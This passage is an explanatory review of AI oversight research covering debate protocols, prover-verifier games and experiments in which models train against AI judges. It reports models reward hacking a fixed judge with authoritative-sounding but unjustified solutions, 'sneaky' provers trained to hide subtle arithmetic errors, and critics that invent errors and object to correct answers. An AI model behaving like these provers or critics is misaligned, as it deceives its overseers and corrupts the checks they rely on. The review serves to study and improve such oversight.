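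The soundness theorem extends this to every strategy the prover can use. For each strategy, there is an estimator against which lying earns the prover an average payoff close to zero, and this estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover. The proof starts with an estimator that treats every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever the prover has a way to tell the estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts the estimates to remove it. The proof also shows that few adjustments are needed.

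This guarantee is weaker than the soundness of the earlier protocols in several ways. It limits the prover's average payoff over a range of questions, so it does not protect each claim individually. The right estimator depends on the prover's strategy, which must be fixed first. The bound on the estimator's work also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so the prover can use only a few at a time. Nobody can run the construction in the proof, because each adjustment requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but training would have to find one.

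### Why true claims need stable arguments

Completeness needs an additional assumption. Suppose an honest prover supports a true claim with a hundred subclaims, all true and all necessary. A dishonest estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives the main claim a probability of zero but each subclaim a probability of 99%. Whichever subclaim the prover challenges, it can expose an error of only one percentage point. The estimator is using the same strategy that was honest in the factoring example.

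The theorem therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. The argument with a hundred necessary subclaims has a ρ of 100. If two thirds of studies support a drug, the argument that most of them do has a ρ of only 4, because the conclusion changes only if a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong.

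An honest prover that can find a stable argument and answer every subclaim in it is guaranteed a positive payoff against any estimator. If all its arguments are unstable, it can lose even though it is right and knows it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this weakness because soundness does not depend on stability, so false acceptance is still limited when arguments are unstable. As before, only the protection against false rejection depends on the kind of argument available.

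Mathematical proofs are poorly suited to debate because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that provers could submit machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

Three researchers found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, then became coauthors of the July 2026 version. The corrected definition of stability uses the probability of each subclaim on its own, where the original used conditional probabilities.

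The same three and Brown-Cohen then found a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), the prover states which subclaims are true. The critic can either show that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case the prover loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round.

Suppose a claim is true only if a majority of 90 papers support it, and the prover says that 60 do. If the claim is false, at least 15 of those 60 papers must be wrong or misdescribed, so a critic that picks one of the 60 at random has at least a one in four chance of finding an error. If the prover instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn the majority, so the critic can object to the argument itself.

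For other kinds of argument, the critic gives each subclaim a weight so that the weights in any set of errors that would change the conclusion add up to at least 1. It chooses the weights with the smallest total, ρ. Picking a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight then finds an error with probability at least 1/ρ. With 60 papers each weighted 1/15, ρ is 4, so the probability is at least 1/4.

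Over d levels of argument, the critic catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, that is 1 in 64, and the chance that 300 debates all miss a false claim is less than 1%. If each claim rests on 99 others, checking everything could take 970,299 judgements. An honest prover with a suitable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to reject the claim. Unlike in prover-estimator debate, the guarantee holds for each question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

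The critic in this protocol only has to understand the structure of the argument and pick at random. It needs no knowledge of the papers, so a trusted program could in principle play the part. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as an oracle can do much better if the critic's own queries are counted. The total number of queries must grow at least in proportion to ρ to the power d.

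### Returning to a single prover

If the second AI system contributes so little knowledge, it may be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes the two systems have the right incentives and equal abilities, and that one of them is truthful. The last assumption worries them most, since it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. They therefore looked for single-prover proofs that work with an oracle. Barbara and colleagues' impossibility result rules these out for computations in general, so Chen and colleagues had to restrict either the computation or the oracle.

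Their first restriction is that the computation must be robust, meaning that its output doesn't change if a small fraction of the oracle's answers do. Suppose it tolerates changes to 1% of them. In the computationally sound version, the prover lists every question and answer, sends a digest of the list as in Kilian's construction, and proves that these answers lead to the claimed output. The verifier then picks entries at random and asks people the same questions. If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, 500 checks miss all the wrong ones less than 1% of the time. If fewer are wrong, the output is still correct. The number of checks depends on the tolerance, not on the length of the list.

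Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a result that depends on every one of their answers means little. They suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

But redundancy does not help in their own example of a contract in which every passage must be correct. If five lawyers judge each of 10,000 clauses, there are 50,000 answers, and changing three of them can still reverse the verdict on one clause and therefore on the contract. The computation tolerates changes to less than 0.006% of the answers. A verifier would need well over 10,000 random checks to find so few errors reliably, so random checking saves no work over asking about every clause.

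The second restriction is that the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. Any database can be put into this form. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers, and the verifier compares them with the oracle at one random point. Different low-degree polynomials rarely agree at a random point, so a single query is enough, even if the computation is not robust. Nobody knows how to put human judgement into this form. Li and colleagues consider it implausible, because it would essentially require reading the code that implements the judgement.

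Robustness and stability are closely related. Li and colleagues point out that a computation that tolerates a fraction ε of wrong answers has a ρ, as they define it, of at most about 1/ε. Neither approach is a special case of the other, since the single-prover protocols need the whole computation fixed in advance, while debaters can break a claim down as they go. But researchers who started from debate and those who wanted to avoid it arrived at similar conditions on the arguments they can check efficiently.

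### The case for a second prover

A knowledgeable critic is most useful for the strict contract. Random checks are very unlikely to find one bad clause among 10,000, and the prover has no reason to point it out. A critic that can predict lawyers' judgements can go through all 10,000 clauses and send a lawyer to the bad one. This does not contradict the lower bounds, because the critic does the searching and only the final check uses human time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give real examples of such flaws, misplaced commas in laws and contracts that cost governments and companies millions of dollars. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues argue more generally that people may need another superhuman system to point out flaws that they could not efficiently find themselves.

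The objections to debate apply to some protocols more than others. In the 2023 protocols, an honest party with enough computing power for the task can succeed against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so the two don't need equal abilities. Prover-estimator debate does depend on relative computing power, because the estimator needs somewhat more than the prover.

The objection about truthfulness is harder to answer. Supporters of debate hope that training both systems to win will make them honest, because honesty is the winning strategy. They do not assume that one of the systems is truthful by nature. The theorems show that an honest winning strategy exists and, in the 2023 protocols, that it takes a feasible amount of computation, but not that training will find it. A summary of UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al.) lists what debate still needs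 to give AI systems the right training incentives: a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees that training explores enough of the possible strategies. Without enough exploration, a critic might never learn to find the bad clause, and under the 2023 default its silence would count as approval.

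## Theory and experiments in prover-verifier training

In all the protocols described so far, a designer decides what the verifier checks and proves that the checks are enough. Nobody knows how to do this for much of the work people give AI systems, such as writing a program that fits a description in English. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* that two neural networks could learn the checks by playing a game. The verifier network tries to judge each claim correctly, and the prover network tries to get every claim accepted.

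In one task, the input is a 10-by-10 picture of red and blue pixels that contains a small plus sign, and the prover claims that the plus is blue. The verifier can look at only part of the picture, so it relies on the prover for a location to check. After training, the prover sends the location of the plus if it is blue. If the plus is red, the prover sends the location of the patch that looks most like a blue plus, and the verifier checks that patch and rejects the claim.

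Anil and colleagues wanted the "possibility of perfect recall" and a "guarantee of perfect precision". Recall is the share of true claims that the verifier accepts, and precision is the share of accepted claims that are true. Some prover must therefore be able to get every true claim accepted, and no prover may be able to get a false one accepted. These requirements are completeness and soundness with no errors allowed. If the verifier makes some errors, precision also depends on how common false claims are, while soundness does not.

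Each network learns by reducing a loss. The verifier's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer, and the prover's is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gives to "yes". The networks therefore cooperate when the claim is true and oppose each other when it is false.

### Who commits first

What the networks learn depends on these losses, but also on which network commits to a strategy first and what it knows about the claim at that point. Either network can go first, or both can commit at once. They can learn the claim before they commit, afterwards or, if they take turns, between the two commitments. Of the eight resulting versions of the game, only two guarantee that every equilibrium is a sound and complete protocol.

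In four versions, the verifier's choice of rule can depend on both the claim and the right answer. The rule can therefore be "always accept" if the claim is true and "always reject" if it is false. Such a rule gives the right verdict on that claim but can't be used to check others.

A fifth version fails because the prover commits first. Suppose half of all claims are true and the verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can commit to messages that reveal which claims are true, or to always sending the same blank message. With revealing messages, the verifier will accept every true claim and reject every false one, but with blank messages it can do no better than give each claim a 50% chance. The prover gets half of its claims accepted either way, but its loss is infinite for a claim with no chance of acceptance and modest for one with a 50% chance, so it prefers the blank message.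 Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after a disinformation tactic.

Now suppose the verifier commits first to accepting a claim only if it comes with a valid certificate. The prover can no longer gain from sending blank messages, so its best response is to send a certificate for every true claim. It has no valid certificates for false claims, so the verifier makes no mistakes. An unsound or incomplete rule would lead to some mistakes, so the verifier has no reason to choose one.

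Anil and colleagues proved that in this order of play, the two networks are in equilibrium if and only if their protocol is sound and complete. This holds whether the prover learns the claim before or after it picks its strategy. The proof assumes that a perfect rule exists among those the verifier can learn.

In the last version, both networks commit to their strategies at the same time, without knowing the claim. The good protocol is still an equilibrium, but so is one in which the prover sends noise and the verifier ignores all messages, because neither network can do better by changing only its own strategy.

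Training a verifier to move first takes a lot of computation because each update must account for how the prover would react. Anil and colleagues instead updated the two networks in turn, seeking an equilibrium of the game in which both move simultaneously. They then tested whether the verifier's rule would also have worked if the verifier had moved first.

### Attacking a frozen verifier

A verifier can do well in training without checking anything. If the prover's messages about true claims happen to differ in style from its messages about false ones, the verifier can learn to recognise the style. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and gave the prover more resources. In one test they kept training the prover against the frozen verifier, and in the other an optimiser adjusted the messages directly to maximise the chance of acceptance.

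In the picture task, the frozen verifier still accepted every true claim. On false claims, it scored 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. In a simpler task with 16 possible messages, it scored 1.0 in both tests. Verifiers trained with a cooperative prover, which always argued for the right answer, scored 0.0 every time.

The tables label this score "precision", while the captions also call it specificity, which is the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. Only specificity fits the scores of zero, because true and false claims were equally common and a verifier that accepted all of them would have a precision of 0.5. The cooperatively trained verifiers therefore accepted every false claim. Their training had not required evidence, because a helpful prover can signal "yes" with any message the two have settled on, but a dishonest prover can send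 that message too.

The picture results come from the best of four training runs, at the point where the frozen verifier did best. Its performance fluctuated throughout training. So the game can produce a robust verifier, but these figures don't measure how often it does. Anil and colleagues also note that there may be hard-to-find false proofs that the verifier would accept.

### How later work weakens the guarantees

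The equilibrium theorem requires a verifier that never accepts a false claim. Furer and colleagues showed in 1989 that such a verifier can only handle claims that have short written proofs. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) argues that if the verifier is allowed to err, the equilibria of the game no longer match valid proof systems. The mismatch arises because the verifier's loss is an average over claims.

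Suppose 99% of submitted programs are correct, and a verifier can run a check that catches 90% of faulty programs but also rejects 2% of good ones. The verifier is wrong about 2.1% of the time if it uses this check, but only 1% of the time if it accepts everything. A verifier trained to be right as often as possible will therefore accept everything, which gives no protection against faulty programs.

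Hammond and Adam-Day solve this by scoring the verifier on its worst cases, adding its highest error probability on any true claim to its highest on any false one. By this measure the check scores 12% and accepting everything scores 100%. They also let the two sides exchange many messages. They proved that the approximate equilibria of this game, with the verifier moving first, are exactly the valid proof systems. But nobody can measure a worst case over all possible claims from a finite set of examples, so Hammond and Adam-Day suggest training a third network to search for the hardest claims. They did not do this in their experiments.

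Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, avoid the problem by training only the prover. A person writes the verifier and proves it sound, so the limit on false acceptance covers every prover and every input. An honest prover that always succeeds must exist, but a trained model cannot be expected to match it, so Amit and colleagues measure how often the model proves its answers correct, averaged over inputs. They call a model that usually succeeds "self-proving".

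*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also uses a learned verifier, which judges the prover's solutions to problems. Completeness requires the prover to solve every problem correctly and get its solutions accepted. Soundness covers only provers from the same model family, on the grounds that a verifier needs to withstand only the kind of model whose answers people will use. This restriction is no longer justified when someone introduces a more capable model. Kirchner and colleagues did not expect any real network to meet either condition exactly, so in practice they looked for high acceptance of correct solutions and low acceptance of incorrect ones from attackers with limited training.

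Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object to definitions of completeness that require the prover to be correct, because a model can get some problems wrong and still give correct, checkable solutions to the others. They define completeness as requiring only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever its answer is right, and soundness as requiring the verifier to reject every solution with a wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

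For any such guarantee, Zhang and colleagues suggest asking whether it limits false acceptance for every prover strategy or only an average error over some set of tasks. It may also be only a training goal, which has to be tested by attack.

| | Soundness covers | Completeness requires | Evidence of soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Every prover | Some prover gets every true claim accepted | Two kinds of attack on a frozen verifier |
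| Hammond and Adam-Day | Every prover, with a permitted error | An honest prover gets each true claim accepted, with a permitted error | Tests with the trained provers |
| Amit and colleagues | Every prover | The trained model proves most of its answers, on average | A mathematical proof about a hand-written verifier |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Provers from the same model family | The prover solves every problem and the verifier accepts | Three kinds of attack |
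| Kim and Lee | Every possible solution | The verifier accepts whenever the prover's answer is right | The sneaky prover from training |

### Right answers without proofs

Amit and colleagues tested their approach on greatest common divisors. Suppose a model says that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6, and supplies the numbers 3 and −2 as proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 30 and 42, and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide this result, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. This verifier never accepts a wrong answer. If the model had said 3, for example, it could not have found a proof, because any multiple of 30 plus any multiple of 42 is a multiple of 6.

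A small language model trained only to give the greatest common divisor of numbers up to 10,000 was right 99.8% of the time. When Amit and colleagues trained a model to imitate accepted proofs as well, it was right 98.8% of the time but proved only 60.3% of its answers. For more than a third of the inputs, it gave the right answer but the verifier rejected its proof. Further training, with a reward whenever the verifier accepted, raised the share of proved answers to 78.3%. Another model, trained on proofs that included intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to calculate the divisor, proved 96.0%.

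In this case, training the model to produce proofs lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. False rejections were a larger problem, but better training greatly reduced them without any risk to soundness. The verifier works only for this one task, and each new task needs a new verifier and a new model.

Developers have since widely adopted a form of the reward method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The program that gives the reward limits false acceptance only if somebody has proved it sound. Software tests, for example, can easily pass incorrect code.

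### Learning to check code

Hammond and Adam-Day tested learned verifiers on programming exercises. For each exercise, they took two human-written solutions and had a language model insert a subtle bug into one of them, typically by changing about seven characters. OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The two best protocols were their new single-prover protocol and a variant with two provers that the verifier could question separately. After eight rounds of training, both improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained without a prover.

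Part of this advantage came from the training method. Each training round used only conversations in which the verifier had judged correctly. A verifier that began by rejecting most programs was mostly right when it rejected, so it trained on its own rejections and became even less likely to accept programs. This happened to the verifier that worked alone and to the judge in a debate protocol. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the right answers during training, the verifier that worked alone became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little.

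Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases in which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols did better than the lone verifier on this measure. It is closer to a worst case than average accuracy is, but it covers only the programs in the test set and the provers they trained. They warn against treating the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety.

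### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI made the best-known attempt to apply the game to language models. They used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems, and aimed for legibility, meaning how easily a reader can tell whether a solution is correct.

They first trained a model only to reach correct answers. It got much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem several times over and eventually became mostly unintelligible. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

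Their alternative was to train a large prover against a much smaller verifier, in several rounds:

1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect solutions to the same problem.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and a sneaky prover for incorrect ones.
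3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data. Both models then start again from their original weights, so the verifier learns from the tricks that fooled its predecessor.

The verifier's rule is fixed before the prover responds to it, the order that Anil and colleagues found to work. A program marks a solution correct if its final answer matches the known one. The method therefore needs the right answer to every training problem, and it counts a bad argument as correct if the argument happens to reach the right answer.

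Suppose the verifier scores a solution 0.8 above the average for its batch. A helpful prover gains 0.8 if the solution is correct and loses 0.8 if it is incorrect, and the signs are reversed for a sneaky prover. Either prover loses 1 for any solution that scores below average, whether or not it is correct. A helpful prover therefore loses less for an incorrect solution that scores 0.3 above average than for a correct one that scores below average.

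The reward that Kirchner and colleagues chose departs from their theory. They proved that equilibria are sound and complete if the verifier moves first and the provers can use any strategy, but they assumed that a solution that fits the prover's role always earns more than one that does not. When they tried a reward closer to this assumption, training went worse. The helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, and a very small network could tell them apart throughout training. A verifier can then learn to recognise which prover wrote a solution, which doesn't help it find errors. With the reward they chose, the same kind of network could do little better than guess by the last round.

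The relative size of the two models also affected training, which worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing budget. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and one prover answered a question about a family's ages in dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round. One possible reason is that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself, but Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor training settings.

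The sneaky prover's errors became harder to spot. When asked how many glasses of lemonade are left after someone sells 60% of them, an early version discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later version calculated how much two flatmates should each pay for paint to cover 1,150 square feet, with each gallon covering 400. It gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates would buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75. The rest of the solution was correct.

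Such solutions could help train AI critics to find subtle errors. However, Hammond and Adam-Day warn that models that learn to mislead a verifier may also become better at manipulating people.

### Attacks on the trained verifier

Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers' robustness by training new provers solely to fool them. They used three rewards and counted the training steps until an attack succeeded. The number of steps generally rose from round to round. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing budget. Against verifiers with a thousandth of the budget, two of the three attacks still worked until round 4.

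Kirchner and colleagues call these tests "far from complete", and say there is no simple way to tell whether a verifier withstands all sneaky provers, even within one model family. The step counts measure how much effort certain attacks take. If one attacker fails ten thousand times, we can be fairly sure that it rarely succeeds, but an attacker that searches differently might succeed at once. More tests of the same kind would not rule this out. In the graph protocol, a coin that no prover can see limits how often the verifier accepts a false claim, even from provers that nobody has built, but nothing comparable limits a learned verifier's errors.

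### Readers with 45 seconds

The verifier stood in for human readers, so the important question was whether solutions that a small model could check would also be easier for people to check. In the main human study, 75 paid raters judged whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four raters who did no better than chance, leaving almost 16,000 judgements.

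Raters became faster and more accurate with each round of the prover's training. By the end, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, which solved far fewer problems. In each round, the study left out about a third of the problems because their sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, so it provides little evidence about the easiest and hardest problems.

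The main study also left out the sneaky prover, and its incorrect solutions were the helpful prover's own mistakes. The evidence on whether people can catch solutions written to fool them comes from an earlier pilot, which Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Ten raters had a minute for each solution and became less accurate on the sneaky prover's work from later rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results, and fatigue alone could explain the decline. The claim that whatever fools a small verifier also fools people therefore has much weaker support than the claim about helpful solutions.

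### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee give accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. OpenAI says the helpful prover achieved half the improvement that training for correctness alone would have brought.

Out of 100 problems, the legible prover would get about 20 fewer right. This may still be a good trade for someone who has to act on the answers. If a reader could spot every error in the legible solutions, they would end up with 60 right answers and no wrong ones. With the other model, they would have 80 right answers mixed with 20 wrong ones that are harder to spot. Real readers miss some errors, so the value of the trade depends on how many more they catch when the solutions are legible.

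It may be possible to get checkable answers without the tax. In this experiment, the model had to use a single text both to work out its answer and to explain it to the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that models could instead solve a problem in rough notes and write it up afterwards, as people often do, and that their own figures might therefore overstate the tax.

Kim and Lee tried this in 2026 with much smaller open models. They first trained a solver only to get the right answer. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work, without changing its answer, so that a small verifier could check it. They also gave the right answer to a sneaky translator, which wrote convincing solutions that ended in wrong answers.

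| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the 2024 method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. That follows fairly directly from the design, since the translator's task is to preserve the solver's answer. It also preserves wrong answers, and the solver got 43% of the problems wrong.

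The 22.3% is a poor guide to the size of the tax under the original method. Kim and Lee changed the models, the prompts, the training algorithm and the verifier's loss, and gave the sneaky prover the right answers. They stopped at the fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. Their prover also had no space to reason before it wrote its solution, which they say could be another main cause of the tax.

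They report that the translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but they did not test whether people found them easier to judge. In one printed example, the task is to find how many books a library lends in total if it lends 42 on one day and three times as many on the next. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's solution works out that the library lent 42 and then 126 books, and gives the correct total, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. To tell which is right, a reader has to notice that the addition is missing and do it themselves.

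## Experiments with critics and judges

In Kim and Lee's library example, a critic could help the reader by pointing out that 42 and 126 add up to 168. But a critic that wins whenever the reader rejects a solution has a reason to object to correct solutions too. In the theorems on debate, a false objection fails because the judge checks the disputed step and finds it correct. In experiments, the judge is a weaker AI model or a person, and may be unable to check the step.

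*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments, which mostly compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a version in which only the debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, though they could show the judge verified quotations from it. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate helped such judges when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues got good results with language models in 2024, again with a text hidden from the judge. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, let the judge see everything the debaters saw and had more mixed results. An early attempt to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate, but the training reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With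 Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) did.

### Training against a fixed judge

In the 2026 experiment, Kenton's team at Google DeepMind studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which trains a model with rewards based on an AI judge's verdicts. The method's main weakness is reward hacking, where the model exploits the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

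The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. A model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash played both prover and critic, with different instructions for each. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and stayed the same throughout training. The prover at first solved slightly fewer problems than the judge could, but soon solved more. The prover's and critic's reasoning was hidden, so the judge saw only the finished solution and critique.

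The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the prover, the prover earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Apart from penalties for bad formatting and excess length, the two rewards added to 1, so the critic gained from every rejection, whether or not the solution was correct. The researchers used the known answers only to measure accuracy and, in a separate run, as the reward.

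| Source of the prover's reward | Peak accuracy on problems held back from training |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding a critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge instead of the true answers. The gain was only two percentage points, and it comes from four runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

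The difference after the peak matters more, because developers who train a model on tasks without known answers cannot tell when accuracy peaks and so do not know when to stop. Without a critic, accuracy fell as training continued, while with one it stayed close to its highest level.

### Why the judge got worse without a critic

To follow the judge's performance, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right, about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. If CA and CR are the numbers of correct acceptances and correct rejections, and FA and FR are the numbers of false ones, the coefficient is

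(CA × CR − FA × FR) / √[(CA + FA)(CA + FR)(CR + FA)(CR + FR)].

Suppose 75 out of 100 solutions are correct, and a judge accepts 70 of these and 5 of the 25 incorrect ones. The judge's coefficient is 0.73. If it accepts 20 of the incorrect solutions instead of 5, the coefficient falls to 0.19. If it instead rejects 45 of the correct solutions, the coefficient falls to 0.18. Either kind of error can lower the coefficient by about the same amount, so we can't tell from a fall which one has become more common, and Kenton and colleagues do not report the two error rates separately.

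Their reward curves do indicate which way the balance of the judge's errors shifted. The share of solutions that a judge accepts, minus the share that are correct, equals the share of false acceptances minus the share of false rejections. Without a critic, the share of solutions accepted rose while the share that were correct fell, so the balance must have shifted towards false acceptance.

The prover had learned to write solutions that sounded authoritative, relied on unjustified shortcuts and misled the judge about how well they had stood up to scrutiny. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge increasingly repeated the prover's steps instead of testing them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that such tricks are easier to learn than mathematics because the same trick works on many problems. They also tried two remedies without a critic. Asking the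 judge to choose between two solutions sped up reward hacking, and asking the prover for short numbered steps lowered its accuracy.

With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer. In one debate, the prover had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. It worked out a lower bound for one part of the expression and assumed that this part could equal the bound. The critic explained in a few sentences that no permitted numbers reach the bound. The judge checked this, agreed, and rejected the answer.

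### Critics that win too often

This result depended on limiting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer texts. Nearly two thirds of the prover's answers were correct at the start of training, so the critic could win this often only by defeating many correct solutions. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the work, that the prover's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

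One version of the critic's instructions described it as an "honest broker" who should confirm correct solutions, and another told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, whichever instructions it had, because conceding usually meant losing.

The standard judge rejected many of these objections. In one debate, the prover correctly found the two values of *x* that make three logarithms a geometric sequence. The critic claimed that the solution contradicted itself over a special case, but the judge worked through the case, found no contradiction and accepted the solution.

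Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written assessment to fewer than fifty words. The critic then mostly bluffed, making up errors and misrepresenting what the prover had written. The judge often believed it, because it could hardly check the objections with so little space to reason.

The researchers tried limiting critiques to 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over. All three limits prevented the collapse and led to similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the prover's accuracy remained stable.

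The 150-word limit may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle mistake. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that it may keep some substantive criticism from the judge, who could then miss real flaws. The limit therefore protects correct solutions but may let more incorrect ones through. A critic that only had to name one wrong step would need very few words, but mathematical solutions written in ordinary prose often skip steps.

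Another remedy is to let the prover answer the critique before the judge decides. In one debate before the weakened judge, the critic vaguely suggested that a derivative might be wrong. The prover replied that the calculation was standard and explained what it established, and the judge correctly accepted the solution. In these runs, the judge's verdicts were most reliable when the prover could reply and least reliable when there was no critic. With a reply, training with the weakened judge came close to the accuracy achieved with the standard judge and a critique alone.

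In preliminary runs, replies brought no benefit with the standard judge. They also gave the prover a new opportunity to sway the judge, and the prover learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic of misconduct. Still, the reply improved the judge's verdicts, even though neither side argued as the researchers had hoped.

### What false rejections do to training

After training, the developers keep only the prover's first answer and discard the critic and the judge. A false rejection during training therefore denies the prover a reward it should have received, but it doesn't deprive any user of a good answer. For this reason, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie. They compare it to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whatever the truth, with the prover as the prosecution. They call the protocol "conservative" because only an overwhelmingly convincing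 solution wins.

Some evidence supports this tolerance. In one experiment with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues told the prover to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. Training overrode the prover's instructions, and the prover went back to solving the problems correctly. The critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them, yet the prover reached roughly the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debates. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training, rather than being instructed to, might be harder to correct.

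Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment by another team, in which a critic learned to exploit a weaker judge with spurious objections, though the prover's accuracy still rose. They note that the model had largely mastered its problems before training, and think this is why the team handicapped it by limiting the length of its reasoning.

A prover can learn from a judge that rejects many correct solutions, as long as correct solutions still earn more reward on average than incorrect ones. For example, if the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones, correct solutions earn three times as much on average. If a critic persuades the judge to reject almost every solution, both rates approach zero and the prover can gain very little by being right. This may be why accuracy rose in some experiments despite many false objections, but collapsed when critiques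 had no length limit.

False rejections matter more if the debate continues after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest sometimes running the full debate on a deployed system to catch undesirable behaviour. A critic that has learned to object to everything would then block good answers, or raise so many false alarms that people ignore them.

A critic that can classify solutions correctly may still fail to lead a judge to the right verdict. In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to train the critic. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

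### When a judge benefits from a critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a judge makes good use of a critic. They did not train any of the models. Their critic could agree or disagree with the prover, so it did not have to attack answers it assessed as correct. In the comparison condition, the prover defended its own answer without a critic. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids.

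Elasky and colleagues give each kind of error as a share of all cases. Dividing by the shares of wrong and right answers gives approximate rates of false acceptance and false rejection:

| Prover and critic / judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with critic | Right answers rejected, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 49% → 22% | 1% → 0% |
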